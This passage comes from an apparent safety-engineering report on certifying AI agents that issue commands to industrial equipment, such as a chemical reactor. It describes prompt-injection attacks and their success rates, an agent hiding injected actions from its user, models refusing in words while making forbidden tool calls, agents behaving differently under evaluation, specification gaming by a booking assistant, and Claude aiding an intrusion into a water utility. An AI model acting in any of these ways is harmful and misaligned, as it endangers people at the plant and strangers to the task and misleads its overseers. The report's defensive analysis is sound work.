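Besides disconnecting the agent, the failsafe in the table must restore a setpoint that engineers know to be safe. Otherwise, if the agent has already sent a setpoint of 120 °C, the control loop will keep heating the reactor towards that temperature. CISA's advice to maintain a "known good state" covers this, but only if someone has defined that state for each stage of a repair.

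Where AI updates control logic, CISA recommends requiring a person to intervene at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state. For the reactor, the start of a bypass would be an obvious point to require this.

The agencies warn that AI systems "may not meet the rigorous safety standards required" in critical infrastructure, that auditors may find AI decisions difficult to trace, and that current international AI standards suit IT better than OT. These warnings agree with the earlier analysis of IEC 61508, but the guidance does not explain how to certify a plant when its AI agent cannot be certified.

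Changes in production can make a model less accurate, so CISA wants owners to validate AI systems continuously and set thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control. Such changes are also a reason to reopen a certificate. If a chemical company changed the recipe in its reactor, tests on the old recipe would no longer be good evidence, even if the agent's model, tools and permissions had stayed the same.

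The guidance is voluntary. Cisco and Nozomi Networks were among the companies that contributed to it, as was the oil company BP.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026. The guidance covers agents in IT environments, but its intended readers include critical infrastructure operators. It recommends limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also reports that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work, so some organisations have evidently gone further than the guidance recommends.

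An owner judging whether an agent is low-risk has to consider everything its permissions allow as well as its intended task. Summarising maintenance emails is a low-risk task, but an agent that does it is not low-risk if it also holds an account that can heat a reactor, because text in an email might lead it to use the account. ASD's ACSC gives a hypothetical example in which an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs.

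The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. This matters because calculations of how many tests an agent must pass assume that the tests resemble real use. An agent that behaves more carefully in a certifier's laboratory could pass 3,000 tests there and still fail more often in the plant. Recorded plant data and realistic emails might make a test harder to recognise, but a certifier could not easily prove that the agent had not recognised it.

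TinyFish quotes the document's most direct advice, which is that until evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". TinyFish interprets this as advice to design for recovery instead of correctness. That works well in an office, where staff can restore a deleted file. Some actions in a plant are also reversible, such as a small setpoint change that the control loop can undo in minutes. A runaway reaction is not reversible, so the priority for the reactor has to be containment.

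### Incident practices from October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for handling agents that do not act as their operators intended. The agencies use the term "super intelligence (SI) agents" and define it broadly, as generative models with software that gives them tools. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, so plant owners are at most a secondary audience.

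Much of the advice is standard security practice, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies also want organisations to build ways to stop an agent quickly, practise using them, and verify containment before letting the agent resume.

NIST, NSA and CISA go further than most industrial security rules by telling organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A plant owner who follows this advice cannot assume that the agent will use only its intended routes. For example, an open administrator page on the command checker is a risk even without an intruder, because an agent trying to finish a repair could use it.

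The document defines an *SI control incident* as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A footnote gives unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators as an example. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the agencies do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident.

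In the invented plant, an agent that loosened the checker's limits on its own initiative would cause a control incident. If it did so by following instructions in a forged vendor notice, the event would be a cybersecurity incident. An agent that misread a figure and sent 120 °C through its permitted account is harder to classify, because it might not have broken any of its operator's rules. The reactor would be equally hot in all three cases, and staff could not tell them apart during the event. A plant should therefore use the same emergency procedure for each, and can classify the incident later, during the investigation.

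Government work on such incidents is still at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's areas for future work include updating its incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The maintenance agent involves all of these parties, since one company supplies the model and another runs the plant.

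### Can plants run without the agent?

Advice to keep a manual fallback assumes that people can still run the plant by hand. Of the 696 practitioners who answered questions about this in the SANS survey, only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without centralised control. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know, Zorz reports.

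Security leaders were more confident. When SANS asked what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their office systems, every leader who answered expected the plant to keep running, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. The questions differed and the sample of leaders was smaller, so the answers do not directly contradict each other. They suggest that before accepting a manual fallback, a certifier should ask operators whether they can run the plant manually, and preferably watch them try. According to Zorz, leaders said only 58% of their tabletop exercises for OT incidents require plant managers and frontline staff to take part.

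Losing an agent is usually less serious than losing centralised control. If the maintenance agent stopped working, the process control system would still hold the reactor at its setpoint, and staff would go back to reading vendor notices themselves. The SANS figures matter more for a plant that lets an agent take over supervisory control and then removes the older automation.

An agent can also become unavailable for commercial reasons. Lee expects a correction in the AI market and asks owners whether they could run manually or on older systems if an AI product vanished overnight. Dependence on suppliers is already common in OT. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they would be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared.

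### Intruders who use AI

In January 2026, an unknown intruder broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered the intruder's materials, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack on the utility from more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

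The intruder used two commercial products. OpenAI's GPT models processed stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish, while Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and refined the tools. The attempt to reach the OT side went as follows:

1. The intruder told Claude to gather information about the office network.
2. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, a product that passes data between OT and office systems. It identified the gateway as a likely route to the utility's equipment, although the intruder had not previously aimed at OT.
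3. Claude studied the vendor's documentation and made lists of default passwords and passwords that might be specific to the utility.
4. An automated attack tried these passwords on the gateway's login page. They all failed.

Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the OT environment. It concludes that AI contributed speed and knowledge, but no new techniques. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long and based entirely on publicly known methods. The model identified the gateway as important within hours of the intruder gaining access to the office network. An intruder with no OT experience would normally take much longer to do this.

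Dragos, which sells monitoring, argues that firewalls and passwords alone will become less effective and that companies need more monitoring. It may be right, although a password seems to have been enough to stop the intruder at this utility. That password was the only barrier on the login page, and a default one could have given the intruder the kind of access that attackers gained at the smaller Polish heat plant.

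The intruder had to guess passwords because nothing Claude tried on the office network produced a valid login. If the utility had run its own bridging agent on that network, with stored credentials for the gateway, the intruder could have looked for those credentials or tried to mislead the agent into using them.

Other reports suggest that this use of AI is spreading. Five US agencies warned in August 2026 that AI-generated scripts were probing Siemens controllers across American critical infrastructure, according to Bureaucracy Times' *AI-Assisted Scripts Are Probing U.S. Industrial Control Systems* (2026). *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, calls AI-enabled threats to OT "no longer hypothetical". Probing and failed logins support that description, but they are not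 evidence of physical damage.

Dragos also wrote that it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. But the models can do more than attackers had done with them by then. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a laboratory test in which the models reached a control network in just over 16 minutes.

### Agents that their users authorised

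An agent can also cause harm while working for its legitimate user. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The next day, ASD (2026) publicly linked the case to *specification gaming*, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. ASD was commenting on the news report and did not describe an investigation of its own.

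The agent behaved this way without being attacked, while pursuing the task its user had given it. The person who lost a place was a stranger to the user, who might have seen the task as a success. A plant owner who measures an agent by completed repairs could miss similar behaviour. For example, an agent told to keep repairs short might request one long bypass to cover two jobs. This would save time, and the supervisor's signature would be genuine, but the reactor would spend longer without its automatic shutdown.

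The case also shows that what an agent can do depends heavily on the system that receives its requests. The gym had a rule about when customers could book, but its software evidently did not enforce the rule against the assistant. ASD advises online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly, because agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly. In a plant, the command checker would enforce such rules.

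ASD also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when those actions might affect other users. The gym customer could have stopped the assistant from removing a stranger from the waiting list if it had asked first. Approval would not have helped if the assistant had asked only whether to book the class.

Stolen credentials are a danger even when the agent makes no mistake. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys or tokens if an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. In its hypothetical example, a customer support agent depends on a third-party scheduling component, and the organisation checks permissions only when the agent starts. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the earlier approval and opens account functions that should need a new check each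 time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The same weakness could arise in the chemical plant without an attacker if the control system gave the agent permission in the morning to raise the setpoint to 95 °C and did not check again after a technician applied a bypass at noon.

Businesses outside heavy industry have had trouble with their own AI agents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) draws on recent incidents to advise companies on limiting agents' autonomy, containing failures and recovering from mistakes. These office incidents are relevant to plants because they involve the same kind of software, but they provide no failure rate for an agent that changes setpoints.

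### The missing industrial cases

News coverage of agents and industrial equipment is mainly about laboratory tests and intrusions. There is no well-documented case of an authorised agent causing harm in operational technology, which is mildly reassuring because such a case would attract attention. However, perhaps few plants have given agents write access so far, and those that have may not report their mistakes.

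In Claroty's survey, 40% of respondents selected safety incidents and hazards when asked about the effects of incidents in operational environments. Even if the question led some of them to count minor events, this would be far more cases than have a published investigation, which suggests that many never become public. The survey does not identify incidents that involved an agent.

Companies may also fail to recognise an agent's part in an incident. Lee writes that too many organisations cannot determine what happened after a problem in their OT systems because they never collected the data. He expects AI to make this worse. His company would profit from more data collection, but his point is supported by the stopped turbine in Poland, which staff first blamed on a contractor's error. Detection has also slowed. Zorz reports that companies in the SANS survey detected 41% of incidents within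 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years.

An accident-free operating record must be very long to support a safety claim. The chemical company tolerates one runaway reaction in 5,000 years. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that runaway reactions are rarer than this would take about 15,000 years of combined operation without one, at comparable plants with comparable agents. A thousand such plants would need 15 years to accumulate that record, and the agents' suppliers would have replaced the models many times by then.

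## Experiments on commands to equipment

Operating experience with agents builds up too slowly to support a safety claim, so researchers also test models directly. Some of the models issue commands to industrial equipment, and others judge whether a command is safe. Most of these experiments are small and use simulated equipment. Their firmest result is about what information a person or program needs to judge a command.

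### One command, two machine states

Suppose an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat window connected to a machine's controller. The same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the state of the light curtain, a set of light beams across an opening in the machine's guard. The machine may run when the beams are clear, because nobody is reaching in, but it must stay still when something interrupts a beam.

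Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give a short proof that no model can reliably judge such a command from its text. Let σ(c, s) be the correct answer, allow or deny, for command c when the machine is in state s. Suppose two states require opposite answers to the same command:

σ(c, s₁) ≠ σ(c, s₂)

A model that receives only the text has the same input in both states. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong in one of them. Random answers do no better. If the model gives the answer that is correct in s₁ with probability q, it gives the one that is correct in s₂ with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct answers is then:

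q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2

A model that denied every command would score the same.

The proof holds for a model of any size, including the strongest models of 2026. The same reasoning applies to conventional programs and to any other missing input. For example, if the command checker in the invented plant receives the reactor's temperature but not its bypass status, it cannot reliably judge a request for 95 °C.

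To test models, Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combines one command with two states that require opposite answers. In 12 pairs, only one value differs between the states. For example, opening the tank's inlet valve is acceptable at a level of 50% but not at 96%. Some unpaired cases brought the total to 50, of which 33 were unsafe and 17 safe.

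Four open models judged each case five times, and the most frequent answer counted. They first received only the command, then also the equipment's safety rules, and finally also the machine's current values. A pair of cases counted as correct only if the model allowed the safe one and denied the unsafe one. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracy and denial rates in the paper.

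| Judge | Correct pairs, text only | Correct pairs, with rules | Correct pairs, with rules and state | Unsafe commands allowed, with state (of 33) | Safe commands denied, with state (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule program | – | – | 15 | 0 | 0 |

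Without the machine's state, no model reliably told the paired cases apart. The three successes were luck, because the models gave different majority answers to identical inputs.

Three of the four models improved when given the state. The researchers then swapped the two states in each pair, which reversed the correct answers. Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in 4 and Llama in 1. The models that had improved were therefore responding to the values themselves, although the test cannot distinguish reasoning from pattern matching.

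Accuracy alone can be misleading. From text alone, Mistral Small denied every command and was right in 33 of 50 cases, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and was right in 17. Their scores differed by 32 percentage points only because the test had more unsafe cases than safe ones. Counting only dangerous mistakes would be just as misleading. With the state supplied, Llama and Mistral Small each allowed one unsafe command, but Llama also denied 15 of the 17 safe ones. Staff would soon look for a way around a checker that denied so many safe commands, so a certifier should ask how many unsafe commands a checker allows and how many safe ones it denies.

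The test is small, and its authors chose the commands and states and wrote most of the rules themselves. Only the filling station's rules come from a real controller program. They did not send any commands to a real or simulated machine. Even if the 15 pairs were a random sample of industrial commands, a score of 13 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The models have 7 to 24 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best models available in late 2026. A current model might solve all 15 pairs when given the state, but it still could not solve them reliably without it.

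The rule program was bound to get a perfect score because it applied the same rules that the researchers had used to define the correct answers. The score confirms that the rules and state were enough to decide every case, but it is not evidence that the rules would keep a real machine safe.

### Commands that text can settle

Some commands can be recognised as dangerous without knowing the machine's state. Taukoor and colleagues also tested 35 commands to set a value outside the allowed range, 87 to bypass a protection and 10 that included a claim of approval without evidence. They compared these with 49 commands that are harmless in normal operation.

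Supplying the rules helped with commands that had values outside the range. Mistral 7B denied 8 of these 35 commands without the rules and 32 with them. Mistral Small denied all 35 without the rules, but it also denied all 49 harmless commands. With the rules, it denied only 18 of the harmless ones. The rules made no significant difference to either model's answers about bypass requests.

Content guardrails, the models that companies put in front of chat systems to flag harmful text, performed poorly. Llama-Guard 3 missed 31 of the 35 out-of-range commands and all 28 in a separate group whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged more of the hazardous commands, but also flagged 26 of the 49 harmless ones. Neither guardrail had the rules or the machine's state, so these figures don't measure how well a fully informed model would perform. They do suggest that a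 plant owner should not rely on an office chat filter to check commands.

The other safeguard was a prompt instruction to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers used Mistral 7B to translate requests into controller actions. It proposed an action for 123 of the 132 hazardous commands without the instruction and still did so for 83 with it, including all 10 that contained a claim of approval. The maintenance agent could encounter such a claim in any email that mentions a supervisor's consent.

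Taukoor and colleagues recommend translating the request, reading the machine's state from a validated source, and checking every applicable rule before allowing or denying the change. The machine's own interlocks stay in place. The state must also not change between the check and the action in a way that makes the decision wrong. In the invented plant, the checker would therefore have to recheck the current setpoint whenever a bypass begins.

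A checker also needs a third answer for when a reading is missing. The test asked the models only to allow or deny. When they had the rules but no state, Qwen gave no clear verdict in 37 of the 50 cases and Llama in 15. Some replies mentioned the missing values, and some of those then assumed them. Assuming that an unknown bypass is inactive would be dangerous, so the checker should refuse the change and pass the request to a person.

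### Models that help to write the rules

Someone has to write the rules for a checker, and a language model can help with that before the equipment runs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, used one to turn a machinery safety standard into a formula for a robot that works beside people. The robot is in a safe state as long as:

distance to the person ≥ maximum relative speed × response time + braking margin

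The braking margin is 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance. A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a response time of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, would have to keep at least 0.5 metres away.

While the robot is running, a fixed program evaluates the formula, and the language model has no part in the decision. Engineers can check the one line that the model helped to produce. Under IEC 61508, a model in this role would probably be a class T3 off-line support tool, because its output ends up in the safety software.

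The weak point is still the distance measurement, which the robot makes with cameras and an image-recognition model. If the model fails to detect a person, the fixed program will apply a correct formula to a wrong distance. Huang and colleagues describe their prototype as a path towards a recognised safety level and do not report a certificate.

### Checking advice against a plant description

A single command is easier to judge than an agent's advice, which comes with a diagnosis, evidence and reasons. An agent may correctly find that a reactor has lost cooling and still recommend an action that the procedure forbids. *ADMITBench*, by Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) at the company Refiant and Imperial College London, describes a way to evaluate the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

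In ADMITBench, the agent's advice becomes a structured record of the action, the evidence for it, the checks already made and the authority claimed. A conventional program compares this record with a plant description written by engineers and applies five pass-or-fail gates. The table shows the gates applied to an invented request by the maintenance agent to raise the reactor to 95 °C during a bypass.

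| Gate | What the program checks | When the request would fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the plant description | It names a reactor that does not exist |
| T1 | The evidence is available, valid and consistent with the plant's state | It relies on a vendor notice that nobody has verified |
| T2 | The record addresses the hazard that matters | It ignores the risk of overheating |
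| T3 | Authority and procedure permit the action | The procedure forbids higher temperatures during a bypass |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences are acceptable | A simulation shows the reactor passing its safe limit |

An action that fails any gate gets no overall score. This rule is sensible because physical consequences make up 30% of the weighted score. Without the gates, an action with no marks for its consequences and full marks for everything else would still score 70%.

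Other features also suit a bridging agent. The plant description fixes how far ahead the simulation must run, so the agent cannot pass T4 by choosing a period too short for the reactor to overheat. The agent also cannot widen its authority by arguing that the situation requires it. Holding, verifying and escalating count as proper actions, and in one test case, on a distillation column, escalation is the only correct response.

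Misra and colleagues have so far published no ADMITBench results for any model. The first release contains two plant descriptions, both by the same project, and no hidden test cases. The verdicts can be no more accurate than the plant descriptions. For example, if an engineer leaves out the rule about temperatures during a bypass, the program will approve a dangerous request every time. Misra and colleagues also warn in the white paper that no result counts as a functional safety certificate or permission to deploy an autonomous controller.

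### Agents that run a factory or a heater

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich let agents operate equipment themselves, though only in simulation. The researchers modelled a small factory in which six modules around a conveyor put wooden blocks on plates, inspect them and deliver them. The agents used Gemma 4, an open model with about 31 billion parameters.

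The researchers compared three arrangements: one agent for the whole factory, one agent per module with no coordinator, and one agent per module under a coordinator. Each arrangement attempted nine tasks ten times. The single agent and the uncoordinated group each completed 84 of 90 runs, and the coordinated group completed 78.

Nearly all the failures came from three tasks with hidden faults. In one, a conveyor segment reported moving a plate that had not moved. The coordinated group found another route in all ten runs, but the single agent did so in only four. In another task, every block in one assembly module was defective. The single agent always switched to the other module, while the coordinated group switched only twice and otherwise kept repeating the failed assembly. An average over all nine tasks hides these weaknesses, so a certifier would need the results for each kind of fault.

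Giving the model the factory's state helped here too. Software tracked each plate's location and added it to the model's input at every step. Without this information, the single agent's success rate fell from 93% to 88%, and its success rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%. The agent could no longer distinguish an equipment failure from an error in its own information about the factory.

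A run counted as complete if the product was delivered, whether or not the equipment was operated safely. In the defective-block task, the coordinated group's two successful runs took 258 and 292 tool calls, although 18 would have been enough if the agents had known about the fault beforehand. That much extra traffic could cause problems on a plant network with fragile controllers, like the one at Browns Ferry. Separate software also removed physically impossible actions from the agents' tool lists, so the success rates are for the agents and this filter combined. Finding a way around a stopped conveyor would be the wrong behaviour if someone had stopped it on purpose.

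Köhle and colleagues suggest an alternative in which agents write a production program and test it in simulation, and an engineer approves it before it runs on real machines. This would turn the agent from one that sends commands to equipment into a development tool, which IEC 61508 handles much better.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tried the harder task of replacing the control loop with language models. The models had to keep the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a setpoint while a fan constantly cooled one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the models with a PID controller, the standard formula in industrial loops, which calculates a correction from the size, duration and rate of change of the error.

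On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error about 35% larger than the PID controller's. In a simulation that paused while the model worked, its error was about three times as large. The newer GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 in the simulation, so a supplier's upgrade can make an agent worse at a particular job. All of these models are old as of late 2026, and better ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

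The model's response time was a separate problem. On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds, and the heaters kept running on the previous command in the meantime. By the time the model answered, the temperatures it had used were out of date. Some control loops in a plant repeat every few milliseconds, much faster than the model could respond.

The models also made mistakes in physics. One model gave both heaters equal power although one heater was already hotter, and another ignored heat losses. One prediction drifted 3.3 degrees from the correct value over 30 seconds. An agent that used predictions like these to judge whether its own setpoint was safe would be a poor substitute for a checker with a validated model of the reactor.

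In the same paper, Vyas and Mercangöz had models plan a route from a fault back to normal operation through a diagram of permitted steps. A program checked each plan and sent any errors back to the model for another attempt. On the largest diagrams, GPT-4o's first plan was valid in 80% of cases, and the model always found a valid one within five corrections.

That is a good result for a checker that knows every permitted step. With an imperfect checker, repeated attempts give the agent more chances to get an unsafe request approved. If a checker wrongly allowed one unsafe request in 33, as Mistral Small did, and its errors were independent, an agent that made five different unsafe requests would have about a one-in-seven chance of getting at least one through. A plant should therefore limit retries and treat a series of rejections as an alarm.

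### An agent that restarts a live process

Defending a plant against intruders can also mean sending commands to equipment. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to decide when to restart parts of a plant under attack. The agent contains no language model and learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in simulation and adjusts its behaviour to reduce a penalty set by the designers.

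The researchers, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built a software replica of a network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network packets and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or it can reset one supervisory computer, one tank process or everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its passwords and network address, which may lock the intruder out but can also interrupt production.

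In 20 runs against each of three types of simulated attacker, the best version of the agent performed nearly as well as one that could see the intruder's every move. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that this version relies on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder might behave differently, and the researchers did not test the agent against other attacks or on other networks.

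The proof about the light curtain also applies to this agent. Restarting a process may be harmless when a tank is half full and dangerous when it is nearly overflowing. The agent receives packet counts but no tank levels, so it cannot distinguish the two situations if the traffic looks the same. The designers deduct 3 points for resetting a tank process, whatever the tank's level, and 10 points for each interval it is left in an attacker's control. With these penalties, a reset is worthwhile once the agent estimates the chance of corruption at above 30%, even if it saves only one interval. A 3-point penalty could be far too low for resetting a reactor in the middle of a reaction.

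Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, and plan to include it in tests on industrial equipment. Pogorelec suggests that a plant could keep the useful part of the system as an advisory tool, showing the estimated progress of an intrusion on a console without using the learning agent. An operator who also sees the tank levels could then decide about the restart.

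### How strong an attacker to assume

Tests of attacking agents matter to a certificate mainly because they inform the target security level. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that agents with network access to commercial controllers achieved a lasting harmful effect on a simulated process in 75 of 240 attempts, or 31%. Townsend reports that AI models met every objective in all eight scenarios of the October 2026 test by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Neither result measures how often attacks on defended plants would succeed.

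The results weaken the assumption behind the security levels in IEC 62443 that an attacker's skills, resources and motivation rise roughly together. A model can now give a person with few resources some of the specific skills of an SL 3 attacker, as one did for the intruder at the Mexican water utility.

An owner who chose SL 2 because likely attackers know little about controllers should therefore review that choice. In the invented plant, this applies to the process control zone. The owner need not raise every requirement to SL 3 and could reasonably start with stricter limits on data flow and on the agent's account. These limits restrict what an intruder can reach, whether the intruder learned about controllers from experience or from a model.

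### Test evidence in a certificate

A certifier could test a command checker directly with paired cases. For each safety rule, the certifier would list the values the rule depends on. For each value, they would define two plant states that differ only in that value and require opposite answers, then confirm that the checker gets both right. A checker with 40 rules and three values per rule would need 120 pairs, few enough to repeat after every change to its software or limits. A failed pair would also help locate the fault, because either the value never reached the checker or the checker used it wrongly.

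The certifier would also need test cases with values close to each limit, and with old, missing or contradictory readings. Taukoor and colleagues did not test such readings, which are common in real plants. Passing every case would show only that the checker follows its written rules, and the plant's hazard analysis would still have to justify those rules.

None of these experiments provides a failure rate for an agent. The factory trials count undelivered products, which may have nothing to do with safety. The number of unsafe commands that a model allowed is closer to what a certifier needs, but it comes from 33 cases. Supporting even a 1% limit on the failure rate would take about 300 tests without a failure. The trials of working agents also left out instructions hidden in the documents an agent reads, which would be the easiest way for an outsider to influence it. A certifier could cite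 tests like these for the checker and its inputs, but should assume that the agent may send any command its tools and permissions allow.

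## Experiments on untrusted text

Prompt injection matters more for a bridging agent than for an office assistant, because the bridging agent holds credentials for both the office and the plant. The agent receives emails in the same input as its instructions, so text hidden in an email can cause it to send a command to a reactor controller. Biba's rules forbid this flow and Hardy's confused deputy illustrates it, but neither shows how often current models follow such injected text.

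### From a calendar entry to a boiler

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated such a crossing with real devices in a home. They sent calendar invitations and emails with hidden instructions to their own accounts, which used Google's Gemini assistant. Nothing happened until the user asked an everyday question, such as which meetings were coming up. The assistant then read the invitation, followed its instructions and used its own permissions to open windows or switch on a boiler.

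The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios. In some, the assistant started other applications on the phone, for example to stream video of the user. This is a form of lateral movement, in which an attack spreads from one compromised system to others connected to it. The attacks needed neither special equipment nor expertise in machine learning. This supports the earlier suspicion that an SL 2 attacker, who has only simple means, could mislead a plant's agent.

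On the researchers' scale, switching on a boiler had a moderate effect on safety, and opening a window had a severe one because a burglar could climb in. Raising a reactor's setpoint during a bypass would belong in the top category, which covers outcomes that can kill.

Google responded by requiring user confirmation for more sensitive actions, checking links and adding classifiers that look for injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such measures could reduce the risks, most of which they had rated high or critical, to between very low and medium. Their demonstration shows that the route exists, but not how often it works.

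### How often injected instructions succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to get 13 models to follow injected instructions. Each scenario gave the agent a harmless task and let the participant control one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page. The participant knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took that action and hid it from its user in its final answer.

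Of two later sources, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports a much higher rate of successful attacks than OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Models | Attacks | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, mostly from 2025 | About 272,000 attempts by people | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *INFUSE* | Several families, including GPT-5 | Injected text in 40 benchmark tasks | 19.6% on average, as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by automatic checks |
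| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Internal tests with an automated attacker | 0.21% |

The rates are not directly comparable. The competition's figures count every failed first draft as an attempt, which lowers them, but participants also knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers would. OpenAI trained and tested GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers from the same programme, so a different attacker might do better. The improvement is still large, since the failure rate was previously 3.77%.

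A low success rate per attempt protects a plant less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt on GPT-6 Astra succeeded independently with probability 0.21%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

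An attacker can also develop attacks on a different model from the one the plant uses. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded. Variants of a single template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

An attack can succeed without disrupting the agent's ordinary work. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a normal part of the task, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A supervisor at the chemical plant might therefore see a repair finished on time and a summary that doesn't mention the changed setpoint.

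None of these tests used industrial equipment. The competition included home automation, and agents with that general kind of tool had the highest rate of the three types tested, 4.82%.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can write a refusal and still make the forbidden tool call, so testing whether it refuses harmful requests in conversation, as suppliers often do, gives poor evidence of how an agent will act.

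In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including pharmaceuticals and infrastructure, and asked them to do forbidden things. The requests came from the user, so the experiment did not test injected text. With a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Much of Claude's advantage came from runs in which it called no tools.

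The wording of the system prompt strongly affected the results. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when the prompt stressed safety, but in only 16% when it encouraged tool use. With the encouraging prompt, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. Even with the safety prompt, the six models together produced 219 written refusals that came with a forbidden call, in roughly 4,500 runs.

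Two papers from October 2026 found that models can refuse a request in writing and still use tools to act on it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that models did this for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of open models' harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. Training the models on more written refusals did not reliably prevent the calls.

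For a plant, the test should therefore record the commands an agent sends and ignore its explanations. The commands also need a barrier outside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira found that software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted the calls about as often as before. In one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it in its written reasoning, but still requested four production credentials on the grounds that the access controls would determine whether it got them. The controls blocked the requests, but the model's caution provided no second layer of protection in that run.

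### Separating the plan from the text

Another approach is to stop untrusted text from influencing important actions, whatever the text contains. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as an information-flow problem, in which software tracks where data came from and which actions it may affect.

Many of these designs use two models. A *privileged* model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model reads the text but has no tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023, and Google DeepMind developed it further in CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL works:

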